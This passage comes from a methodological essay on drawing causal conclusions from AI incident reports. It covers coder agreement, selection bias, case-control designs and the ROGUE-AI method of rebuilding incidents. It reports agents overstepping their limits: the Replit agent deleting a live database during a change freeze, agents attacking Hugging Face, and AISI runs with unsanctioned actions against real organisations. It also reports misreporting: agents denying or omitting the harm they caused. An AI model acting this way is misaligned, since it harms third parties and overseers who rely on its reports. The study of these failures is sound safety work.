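Two of the 20 incidents involved legal advice or court citations that a chatbot had invented. Both coders put these incidents in the "safety and compliance" class because of the legal consequences, so they agreed on a label that does not identify the mechanism, which was a model failure.

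Wang and colleagues used two models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, to label 253 incidents. The models disagreed on at least one label in 134 of them, and a third model, from OpenAI, settled the disagreements. The same OpenAI model later relabelled the 72 incidents with real-world harm as a check, so part of that check compared its labels with its own earlier decisions. One of the researchers also read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and root cause in all of them. This is reassuring, though it is easier to accept a proposed label than to arrive at it independently. Even with no errors in 30 incidents, the true error rate could be nearly 10 percent.

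The relabelling supports the study's finding about attackers more strongly than its ranking of root causes. It changed the attacker label in only 6 of the 72 incidents. Even if all six had gone the same way, at least 56 incidents would have had no attacker, so this kind of error does not threaten the conclusion that most real-world harm involved none. The relabelling changed the root cause in 17 incidents, and "wrong target" led "unchecked authority" by only 23 incidents to 21, so the order of those two causes is unreliable.

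None of these figures applies directly to people who code news articles. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describes how annotators apply the taxonomy of harm that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, developed for the database. Two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the results, and the team checks a random selection before publication. According to Paeth and colleagues, CSET reduced the variation between annotators by refining its definitions, examples and questions, but could not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Paeth and colleagues add that it may be impossible to know whether the harm would have occurred without the AI system, an uncertainty that better instructions cannot resolve.

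### How coding errors change the results

Random coding errors usually distort the recorded share of each cause, even in a large collection, where people often expect them to cancel out. Suppose cause X is responsible for 80 percent of incidents and cause Y for 20 percent, and coders identify either one correctly 80 percent of the time. In 100 incidents, they label 64 of the 80 X incidents correctly and mistake 4 of the 20 Y incidents for X. The recorded shares are then 68 percent X and 32 percent Y.

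The error brings the two recorded shares closer together because there are more X incidents to mislabel. Adding more incidents with the same error rate would leave the recorded split at 68/32. The error also makes trends look smaller. If X's true share fell from 80 to 60 percent, its recorded share would fall from 68 to 56 percent, a drop of 12 points instead of 20.

Coding errors affect rare causes most. If a cause is responsible for 2 percent of incidents and coders are right 95 percent of the time, they correctly identify about 2 incidents in every 100 but wrongly add about 5 more. The cause then appears to account for nearly 7 percent of incidents, and most of the incidents with that label don't belong there. An analyst looking for a common pattern in that category will mainly be reading about incidents with other causes.

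Errors can cancel out in the totals if they are equally frequent in both directions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used language models to judge whether incidents were examples of people relying too much on AI, and one of its authors coded 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' votes. The models and the author each found overreliance in 37 incidents, but they agreed on only 26 of them, and each counted 11 that the other rejected. Overall agreement was 78 percent and kappa was 0.53. The paper treats the labels as adequate for describing broad trends, and recommends more human coders and a larger sample before anyone compares rates between categories. That seems right, although even a broad trend is reliable only if the errors stay balanced over time.

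### Agreement on the wrong answer

High agreement shows that coders read the material in the same way, not that the material is correct. Wang and colleagues describe a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and found human error. Coders who had only the headline would all have wrongly blamed the AI agent, with a kappa of 1.

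Wang and colleagues checked each of their 253 records against the most detailed source available and corrected 76. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model, and only two records contradicted their sources outright. Outright errors about what happened may therefore be uncommon. Articles that give one plausible cause and leave out the others are probably more common, and this kind of check would catch the omission only if a better source existed.

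Language models used as coders can agree because they share a mistake. Two copies of one model have the same training and therefore much the same tendencies. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from overlapping text, so if one labels every incident with a deleted database as the agent's fault, others may too. Human coders also share assumptions, especially when they have trained together. Agreement between a person and a model is somewhat more informative than agreement between two models, provided the person labels first.

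*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) shows why it matters whether a coder labels incidents before or after seeing the models' answers. Its author labelled 1,200 incidents involving language models to create a reference set. The author's blind labels differed from the consensus of several models 75 percent of the time, but the final labels differed in only 553 cases, or 46 percent. If the first figure covers the whole set, the author must have switched to the models' answer in at least 347 cases.

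The models may have noticed details the author missed, or the author may have deferred to them when a category was ambiguous. With only one reviewer, it is impossible to tell which. The paper attributes the high rates of disagreement to ambiguous categories and identifies the use of a single reviewer as its central limitation.

### What more coders can repair

Additional coders help if their mistakes are independent. When three such coders, each right 80 percent of the time, vote between two causes, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. In the example with a true split of 80/20, the recorded split would improve from 68/32 to 74/26. If all three make the same mistakes because they read the same incomplete article, voting doesn't improve accuracy. A team with money for a third coder might do better to spend it on finding a court filing or asking the developer for logs.

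Publishing the disagreements takes little effort and preserves information that a consensus label hides. In the example with 20 incidents, both coders chose "AI" for 11 and disagreed about 6. AI's share could therefore be from 55 to 85 percent, depending on how the disagreements are settled, and a reader who saw only a final figure of 70 percent would not know this. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for at least one CSET annotator's labels, *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Researchers could use such records to repeat an analysis with each annotator's labels in turn.

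Studies also need to measure agreement before the coders discuss their answers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* did this for a random 150 of its 1,331 incidents. It would help even more if coders recorded why they disagreed, since a slip needs correcting, an ambiguous definition needs a clearer rule, and a missing fact needs the label "unknown". The MIT team is considering a related change that would have models score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one.

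**Error correction** can repair totals if researchers know how accurate the coding is. When there are two causes and coders are equally accurate for both, the calculation is

true share = (recorded share + accuracy − 1) / (2 × accuracy − 1)

With a recorded share of 68 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent, the formula gives 0.48 / 0.60, or 80 percent, which is the true share. The result is sensitive to the accuracy figure. Researchers who assumed an accuracy of 75 percent would calculate a share of 86 percent, and those who assumed 85 percent would calculate 76 percent. The formula also doesn't correct individual labels, so researchers can't use it to decide which incidents to reread.

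To estimate coders' accuracy, researchers need incidents whose causes they know from better evidence than the original report, such as a thorough investigation with access to logs. Few AI incidents have been investigated this way, and those that have are probably more serious and better documented than the rest, so coders may find them unusually easy to classify. Researchers could instead estimate accuracy from how often coders agree. If the coders' errors are independent, two coders who agree 68 percent of the time on a choice between two causes are each right about 80 percent of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often than equally accurate coders with independent errors would, so researchers would overestimate their accuracy and correct the totals too little.

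## Drawing conclusions from few and related cases

A feature shared by nearly all the incidents in a collection may have nothing to do with the harm, even if coders have labelled every incident correctly. In the invented data on database deletions, 80 of the 100 deletions happened without an approval step, but that would be no reason to blame the missing step if 80 percent of all runs lacked one.

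### What failures alone can show

Political scientists call this problem selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome that needs explaining. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed every time. One argument was that developing countries had grown quickly because their governments kept labour unions weak. The fast-growing countries did have weak unions, but so did many slow-growing ones.

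People who study only failures usually still compare them with other cases, but informally. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, point out that case studies often rely on background cases, which researchers use in their analysis but never formally examine. Someone who reads reports of 80 deletions without an approval step, and blames the missing step, is probably assuming that most ordinary runs have one.

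In 1843, John Stuart Mill set out rules for inferring causes from a few cases. Under his method of agreement, if several cases of an outcome have only one feature in common, that feature is the cause. Under his method of difference, if a case with the outcome and a case without it differ in only one feature, that feature is the cause.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991) that these methods need very strong assumptions when there are few cases: causes always produce their effects, each outcome has a single cause, causes don't interact, and the records contain no errors. His example was drunk driving, which causes crashes even though some drunk drivers get home safely and some sober drivers crash.

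These assumptions also fail for AI agents. In the earlier invented experiment, agents that had lost a safety rule and had a password to a live database deleted live data in 30 percent of runs. If two such runs differ only in that one user mentioned a deadline, and deadlines have no effect, there is a 21 percent chance that only the run with the deadline ends in a deletion. Someone using the method of difference would then conclude that the deadline was the cause. They would also rule out the missing rule and the password, because the harmless run had both.

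Failures can still settle some questions:

| Claim about a feature | What would refute it | Can failures alone do this? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm never happens without it | One incident without the feature | Yes |
| The harm always follows from it | One harmless run with the feature | No |
| It makes the harm more likely | Harm is no more common in runs with the feature than in comparable runs without it | No |

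For example, Bouke's audit of 22 agent incidents includes three in which the agent broke its limits even though it could have completed its task within them. If the coding is right, one of these is enough to refute the claim that agents break their limits only when their task is impossible.

A single failure can also reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task with a command, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. This case shows, without a comparison group, that an agent may keep going because it has no working way to quit, but a comparison is needed to find out how often that happens or how much harm a working command would prevent.

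### Three counts from 22 incidents

Bouke's audit covers incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026 in which agents went beyond what their operators had permitted, or tried to. Three of its counts look like findings about causes.

In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the forbidden action to take effect. The other two were experiments that researchers had confined to a closed test environment. This result is nearly true by definition, because people seldom report attempts that the environment blocks. Suppose agents made 2,000 forbidden attempts and their environments blocked 1,980 of them. If developers reported all 20 successes but only 2 of the blocked attempts, the environment would have allowed the action in 20 of 22 reported incidents, exactly as in the audit, despite blocking 99 percent of all attempts.

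As Bouke recognises, the reports omit the number of blocked attempts, so they can't be used to estimate how permissive the environments were. They also can't be used to judge the importance of the most common weakness, an open route to the internet, which appears in 19 of the 22. For that, a researcher would need to know how many test environments had an open route and no incident.

In 13 of the 22 incidents (59 percent), the report states that the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help. If the incidents were independent random draws from all such incidents, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 77 percent. They are not, so the true uncertainty is larger and has no simple formula. Another five reports do not mention stopping. If all five agents continued, the share would be 82 percent.

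The figure is also a poor guide to how often agents stop in general. An agent that stops before doing anything forbidden produces no incident, so the audit would miss the most successful stops. The audit contains mainly agents that stopped late or not at all. Google's Gemini, for instance, broke into three real systems and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.

Six of the 22 incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. For nine others, the reports don't make clear whether it could. The share of infeasible tasks could therefore be anywhere from 27 percent (6 incidents) to 68 percent (15 incidents). Those bounds also depend on the coding, and a second coder agreed with the first on feasibility in only 55 percent of the incidents (kappa 0.33). They disagreed mostly because one coder inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

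Even a precise share would need to be compared with the share of infeasible tasks across all such tests. If about a quarter of all those tasks were infeasible, we would expect roughly 6 infeasible tasks among 22 incidents by chance.

### How many separate cases there are

Many of the incidents are related, but the confidence interval of 39 to 77 percent treats them as independent. At least eight of Bouke's 22 incidents came from OpenAI, and three entries name the same outside evaluator, Irregular. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that one partner built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Bouke names Irregular in one of those four, so Irregular was probably the partner in all of them. Its exercises therefore probably account for six of the 22 incidents, those four and the two others that name it.

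Lemieux and Abouzeid's own set of 18 incidents also contains related cases. They group incidents that share an organisation, an environment and a chronology into "complexes", and do not treat incidents within a complex as independent replications. Anthropic's four incidents form one complex. All four involved the same internet connection, left open by mistake, so closing it would probably have prevented them all. The four incidents are good evidence that this setup was dangerous, but they add little evidence about other setups.

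Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of incidents, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the incidents in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than incidents in different groups) to 1 (identical). Nobody has measured *ρ* for AI incidents. If the 22 incidents came in groups of about four and *ρ* were 0.5, they would contain as much information as 9 independent incidents. The interval around 59 percent would then run from about 29 to 84 percent.

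Large numbers within one incident can mislead in the same way. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, but they should not be counted as 700 independent cases. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one model, and they were reading each other's messages. In a random sample of 30, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. According to METR, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in quickly. That figure applies to one group of interacting agents, so it would be a mistake to use it as the probability that an agent working alone would attack.

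METR's transcripts also came from a search for agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the great majority never used the board, so the transcripts leave them out. An analyst could use the transcripts to study how participants reasoned, but not what made participants different from the other agents.

It is often unclear what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AIID, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. It is also unclear when the scandal began or ended. The AIID's editors have proposed a category of "variants" for incidents that involve the same AI system and causes as a known incident and produce similar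 harms.

The choice of unit can change a percentage drastically, even when the facts stay the same. Bouke's entry for Gemini covers three intrusions. If each intrusion counted separately, agents would have continued in 13 of 24 incidents, or 54 percent. If each agent that attacked Hugging Face counted separately, the share would be 712 of 721, or 99 percent.

A single entry can also hide differences between the cases it covers. Bouke codes the cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as one incident with an infeasible task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs, and in some of them the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

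### A ratio of 47

The Hugging Face breach is one of the few cases in which a developer has published figures that allow a comparison. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test that the agents were taking. That is 22 percent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 percent were among these 198. (This is a share of the tasks discussed, not of the messages.)

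The 93 percent would mean little alone. If 93 percent of all the tasks were unsolved, agents could have been discussing tasks at random. It becomes informative next to the 22 percent. Bouke combines the figures as follows, where *D* is the number of tasks discussed:

- The share of unsolved tasks that agents discussed is 0.93*D* / 198.
- The share of solved tasks that agents discussed is 0.07*D* / 700.
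- The ratio of these shares is (0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700), or about 47.

*D* cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks agents discussed. An unsolved task was 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board.

The arithmetic is right, and the result is not very sensitive to the inputs. Because 93 percent is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. Bouke assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks, but *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, puts the benchmark at 869 tasks. With 198 of 869 tasks unsolved, the ratio would be 45. The figures also imply that agents discussed at most about 15 of the solved tasks, or 2 percent, even if they discussed every unsolved one.

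It is harder to tell whether having an impossible task made agents turn to the board. OpenAI calls the unsolved tasks a significant factor, and the ratio is much better evidence for this than a count of incidents would be, but several other explanations remain.

Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that a task no model has solved may be impossible or just very hard, and that telling the two apart would require matched comparisons of blocked and feasible tasks under identical safeguards. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is well above the 22 percent that no model has solved, so the unsolved tasks and the impossible ones are probably different sets.

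Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing participation near zero at the three lowest of seven levels of reasoning effort and about 7 percent at the highest. An agent also leaves once it solves its task, while a stuck agent has more time to find the board. If impossible tasks kept agents working longer, the extra time is part of how those tasks led to trouble, and an analyst should not adjust for it. But if OpenAI happened to allow more effort on the unsolved tasks, the extra time is a confounder, a separate factor that distorts the comparison.

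The ratio compares tasks, not agents or attempts. If OpenAI assigned more agents to the unsolved tasks, those tasks had more chances to appear among the incidents.

A ratio as high as 47 rules out weak confounders. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959, during the debate about smoking and lung cancer, that a hidden factor can fully account for a risk ratio only if it is at least that many times as common in the exposed group as in the unexposed group. Here, the factor would have to be at least 47 times as common among unsolved tasks as among solved ones. Few features meet that condition, but difficulty could, because "never solved" is itself a measure of difficulty. For example, if all the unsolved tasks and only 2 percent of the solved ones were extremely hard, extreme difficulty would be 50 times as common among the unsolved tasks.

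If impossible tasks caused the behaviour, OpenAI could prevent it by removing those tasks or rewarding agents for reporting them. But if extreme difficulty is enough, the behaviour would continue after those changes, because a test of a model's maximum ability has to include very hard tasks.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI published something that almost no other incident report contains, the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. These are the results by model, worked out from AISI's totals:

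| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A reader who saw only the ten bad runs would know that nine involved Mythos 5, but not whether AISI had tested it more often. The totals show that more frequent testing isn't the explanation. If the two leading models were equally prone to such actions and the runs were independent, a gap between them at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

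But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI states that the 19 actions came primarily from one sustained line of activity by one agent and were not separate incidents. If one Mythos 5 run led to several of the others, the comparison between models is based on far fewer than ten independent events. It still points towards a difference between the models, but the 2 percent figure overstates the evidence.

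Every run, including the 112 uneventful ones, had internet access and disabled filters, so these conditions were not enough to produce the behaviour. They may still have been necessary, but AISI can't estimate their effect from these runs because the conditions never varied.

The prompts did vary between runs. In some, an error led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI concludes that this does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with the correct instructions. The failures alone support this conclusion because they show that the faulty prompts were not necessary for the behaviour, but they do not show whether the prompts made it more likely.

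To show whether faulty prompts were more common in the bad runs, AISI would have to publish how many of the other 112 runs had them. If 6 of the 10 bad runs and 67 of the other 112 had faulty prompts, the proportion would be about 60 percent in both groups, and there would be no sign that the prompts mattered. If only 11 of the 112 had them, the odds of a faulty prompt would be about 14 times as high in the bad runs. AISI has reviewed all 122 runs, so it could probably provide these counts without a new experiment.

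### Case-control and case-crossover comparisons

In a case-control study, researchers compare how common a suspected cause is in the failures and in a sample of comparable harmless runs. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases, and it suits rare AI failures too, because researchers don't need data on every case where nothing went wrong.

The invented data on 100,000 agent runs show how much work this saves. Suppose researchers compare the 100 deletions with a random 400 of the harmless runs, and find that 200 of the 400 had no approval step:

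| | Deletion | No deletion (sample) |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 80 | 200 |
| Approval step | 20 | 200 |

The odds ratio is (80 × 200) / (20 × 200), or 4. When the harm is rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks, which was also 4 in the full data. The researchers would have read 500 logs instead of 100,000. The smaller sample makes the estimate somewhat less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.4 to 6.8.

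The difficult part is choosing the comparison runs. They should come from the same population as the failures, so that any of them would have entered the study as a failure if it had gone wrong. If the failures come from small companies that post about their accidents, and the harmless runs come from a bank with strict controls, the study will mostly measure the difference between small companies and banks. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) observes that disputes about selection bias in political science are often about which frame of comparison is appropriate. For the Hugging Face case, the frame could be all ExploitGym runs, only those on very hard tasks, or only those by agents that had found the message board, and the choice determines which question the study answers.

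When a suspected cause comes and goes during a run, a case-crossover study can compare the period just before the harm with an earlier period in the same run. The epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure proposed the design in 1991 to study what triggers heart attacks. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so lasting differences between patients, such as age, can't distort the result.

For AI agents, the suspected trigger could be a summary that replaces the agent's full history. Suppose researchers have logs of 50 runs that ended in a deletion. For each run, they check whether a summary occurred in the ten steps before the deletion, and whether one occurred in ten steps an hour earlier. In 18 runs, a summary occurred only in the period before the deletion, and in 6, only in the earlier period. The other 26 runs had a summary in both periods or neither, so they don't affect the estimate. The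 estimated odds ratio is 18 / 6, or 3. The model, the company and the agent's permissions stayed the same within each run, so they can't explain the difference between the two periods.

This design can mislead because long runs fill up an agent's memory, so summaries may become more common as a run goes on. Summaries would then tend to precede deletions even if the summaries were harmless. Researchers can check for this by comparing the same two periods in runs that ended well. The design also cannot test a cause that stays the same throughout a run, such as the choice of model.

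A case-crossover comparison could still clarify some causes that seem obvious in hindsight. The engineer in the invented database case had approved forty earlier requests as quickly as the disastrous one, so the comparison would find no difference in her speed. Her quick approval still contributed to the deletion, but the wrong address, not her speed, explains why it happened that day and not on one of the forty earlier occasions.

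### What the logs would have to contain

Both designs depend on logs of ordinary runs, and on logs that record more than the final result. Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row for every attempt. It would include:

- whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits;
- whether an attempt went beyond those limits, and whether the environment blocked it;
- whether the agent tried to stop or ask for help, and whether the system let it;
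- how many attempts the agent was allowed, and whether it knew the limit.

Developers can record blocked attempts. In one set of tests that Bouke cites, agents under a strict policy had an action blocked in 33 percent of 2,051 trials. Only one of the 22 incident reports states whether the agent had any way to stop, and it does so because the command failed.

The limit on attempts matters because agents that are as likely to do something forbidden as to finish properly at each attempt can still produce very different totals. Suppose either outcome ends the run. If each outcome has a 1 percent chance per attempt, about 9 percent of runs will end in a forbidden action within ten attempts. If each has a 10 percent chance, about 45 percent will. With no limit, the figure would be 50 percent for both agents. A run that reaches its limit also can't be counted as a safe stop, since nobody knows what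 the agent would have done next.

Researchers' own tests could be a better source than incident reports, but researchers rarely publish enough about them either. Bouke also audited 102 evaluations of agents. Only 26 released step-by-step records, and six of those were incomplete. Of the 102, 79 did not separate runs that reached their limit from other failures, and the same number did not distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones. No evaluation published everything on Bouke's list. The closest released 840 complete runs, including blocked attempts, but did not record whether agents chose to stop. Bouke designed the list around a particular model of how agents fail, so other researchers might reasonably want a different list, but it would be hard to leave out blocked attempts and harmless runs under any model.

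### Borrowing from drug safety

Most public collections will not have complete logs any time soon. Drug regulators have long worked with a similar problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects, but often don't know how many people took the drug or how many side effects went unreported. They therefore look for combinations that turn up more often than the rest of the database would suggest. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

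PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the side effect, *b* is the number of other reports about the drug, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs.

The same calculation could work for an AI incident database. Suppose it holds 200 reports about coding agents, 30 of which involve lost data, and 2,000 reports about other AI systems, 50 of which involve lost data. The shares are 15 and 2.5 percent, so the ratio is 6. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use coding agents. If users of coding agents reported every kind of problem twice as readily, 60 of 400 reports would involve lost data, and the ratio would still be 6.

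If users became more willing to report lost data in particular, the ratio would rise even if the agents were no more dangerous. The ratio also depends on what else is in the database. Adding 2,000 reports about chatbots and self-harm would halve the share of other reports that involved lost data and raise the ratio to 12. Duplicate reports of one dramatic deletion could also raise it.

The US Food and Drug Administration attaches similar warnings to its database of side effects. A report does not establish that the drug caused the event, and the number of reports does not show how often the event occurs. Some reports are duplicates or lack important details. Regulators treat a high ratio as a "signal", a reason to look more closely at the individual cases and seek better data. For coding agents, a ratio of 6 would be a good reason to ask developers for a few hundred logs of harmless runs,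 which is enough for a case-control study.

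## Testing a blamed cause by rebuilding the incident

Researchers who cannot get logs of harmless runs can produce some themselves. They rebuild the incident in a simulation, make a second copy without the suspected cause, and count how often agents do harm in each. Wang and colleagues designed ROGUE-AI, a chain of AI agents and ordinary programs, to do this with public reports. Taking one incident from the first web search to the final test costs about $3.28.

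In their running example, from July 2025, the Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although nobody had attacked the agent. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

### From a report to a causal claim

ROGUE-AI first compares each report with the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. Of the 253 reports, this check confirmed 168 unchanged, corrected 76, contradicted two, and left seven unconfirmed.

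The Replit case shows why this step is needed. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* reports that the agent delayed recovery by wrongly claiming that nobody could restore the data, so the loss was probably not permanent. NDTV quotes a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data during development work. Masad also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

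The next step turns the report into a claim with five parts. For Replit, they are:

- the task *T*, fixing a bug in a demonstration app;
- the environment *E*, a code repository under a freeze on changes;
- the hazard *H*, a set of software tests that use the live database;
- the action *a*\*, running those tests;
- the harm *h*, the loss of live records.

The claim is that agents cause the harm more often when the hazard is present. For a given model *M*, the size of the effect is

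τ<sub>M</sub> = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The first term is the probability of harm with the hazard and the second is the probability without it. The "do" notation means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard. This differs from comparing companies that happen to share a database against those that don't, because the companies that share one might also be careless in other ways.

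A coding agent then builds two versions of the incident. In the first version of the Replit rebuild, a user asks for a fix to a broken search function. The test software deletes and recreates a table in the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. The second version, the matched control, differs only in lacking the blamed cause. It has the same task and freeze, but its tests use a temporary database.

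Finally, several current models work on both versions, and a program then checks the database, rather than the agents' own accounts, to decide whether harm occurred. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

Models wiped the live records in about half of the Replit incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that the shared database can cause such a deletion. But the rate depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna left the records intact in all 6 of its main sessions and in 60 repeats.

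The AI Incident Database lists "AI" as the main cause of the Replit deletion and classifies the incident under a lack of capability or robustness. In the rebuild, the same AI models stopped deleting records when one setting changed, a factor the label omits.

### Five conditions for a fair test

Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid rebuild:

| Condition | Requirement | Replit rebuild |
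|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm in the incident version | A script that acts recklessly wipes the records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the control | The same script leaves the records intact |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Only the database used by the tests changes |
| Natural path | Ordinary work leads to the hazard, with no more pressure than in the report | Running tests is a normal way to check a repair |
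| Fidelity | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The freeze matches the reports, but the route to the deletion may not |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that simulation. The last two conditions determine whether the simulated hazard is the one in the original report.

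The Replit rebuild is weakest in how closely it matches the incident. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes screenshots in which the agent admitted running "npm run db:push", a command that normally updates a database's structure, because it "panicked" when the database looked empty. Agents in the rebuild run a set of tests instead. A shared database could be a cause in both cases, since it lets development work reach live data. But an agent that runs tests may change a database without realising it, while one that runs an update command during a freeze is openly breaking the rule. The rebuild is therefore better evidence about the shared database than about why Replit's agent ignored the freeze. The agent's own account is also weak evidence, because the agent misreported other things it had done.

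### What the 89 percent counts

The researchers made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each version. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 18 to 33 percent of incident sessions and in at most 1 percent of control sessions. Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89 percent of the rebuilds, a total they reached in stages:

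| Stage at which harm first occurred | Rebuilds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with five current models | 57 | 53% |
| Older or weaker models, rebuild unchanged | 23 | 74% |
| After changes to the rebuild | 16 | 89% |
| Never | 12 | |

A rebuild counted as reproduced if a single incident session ended in harm, which is a low bar. If a model runs 15 times in each version and one of the 30 sessions ends in harm by chance, that session is as likely to be in the incident version as in the control, so the rebuild has a 50% chance of counting as reproduced.

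The researchers therefore also ran a statistical test on each rebuild and corrected for the large number of tests. In the main runs, 32 rebuilds passed, which the researchers call "supported". Another 23 produced some harm but too little to pass, 51 produced none, and two had no control. So only 30 percent of the rebuilds have firm statistical support from current models.

The results seem repeatable within a given rebuild. When the researchers ran 15 rebuilds 30 more times with GPT-5.6-luna, the same ones produced harm as before, and no others did. The controls produced no harm in 600 sessions.

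Twenty-three rebuilds reproduced the failure only with older or weaker models, so a failed test on current models is not enough to refute the reported cause. In one rebuild, based on a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, no current model repeated the mistake, but the small model Llama-3.1-8B did. The reported cause may have led to the original incident but have no effect on newer models.

The 16 that needed changes are harder to interpret. Some reports had left out an essential detail, for example that a product automatically displayed images in the agent's replies, which sent data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Adding such details is legitimate, but the researchers kept revising a rebuild until a model caused harm or they ran out of changes consistent with the report, which biases the results towards success. They made every change to the controls too, which keeps the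 comparison between the two versions fair but doesn't remove the bias from the 89 percent.

Of the 12 rebuilds that never worked, seven involved destructive commands or cloud systems. The reports of those seven incidents described the harmful command but little of the session before it. In the other five rebuilds, no model took the reported step.

### Faults in the rebuilds

Later checks found that in seven successful rebuilds, including five of the 32 supported ones, every control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard. In two other supported rebuilds, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. Together, these five and two rebuilds leave up to seven of the 32 supported results open to doubt.

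The outcome can also depend on who builds the simulation. Wang and colleagues had a different model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the original simulations. Harm occurred at similar rates overall, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the old. But the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since each version had only about three incident sessions. Even so, the overall rates are more reliable than the result for any one report.

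The researchers also rebuilt the first stage of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents began to use a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave half of them a task they could not finish because their decryption key had gone to another agent. When a line in a settings file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted a request for their key. When that line listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents posted.

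The reported probability of such a gap by chance is 0.0003. But as in the original incident, the agents were not independent, because all 35 stuck agents read other agents' posts. The rebuild also stops before the break-in, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems that an offline simulation couldn't recreate.

### The probability of necessity

Harm rates of 18 percent with the hazard and 1 percent without it show that the hazard matters. After an incident, though, people usually ask whether this particular harm would have happened anyway, and the two rates don't directly establish that. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity (PN) for this question. It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both the cause and the harm occurred.

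Nobody can observe the same run with and without the hazard, so experiments can only set limits on PN. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive a lower bound:

PN ≥ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the harm rate with the hazard and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the rate without it. The bound assumes that the two groups of runs differ only in the hazard, which is a reasonable assumption when the experimenter assigns the hazard. With rates of 18 and 1 percent, the bound is 0.17 / 0.18, or about 0.94.

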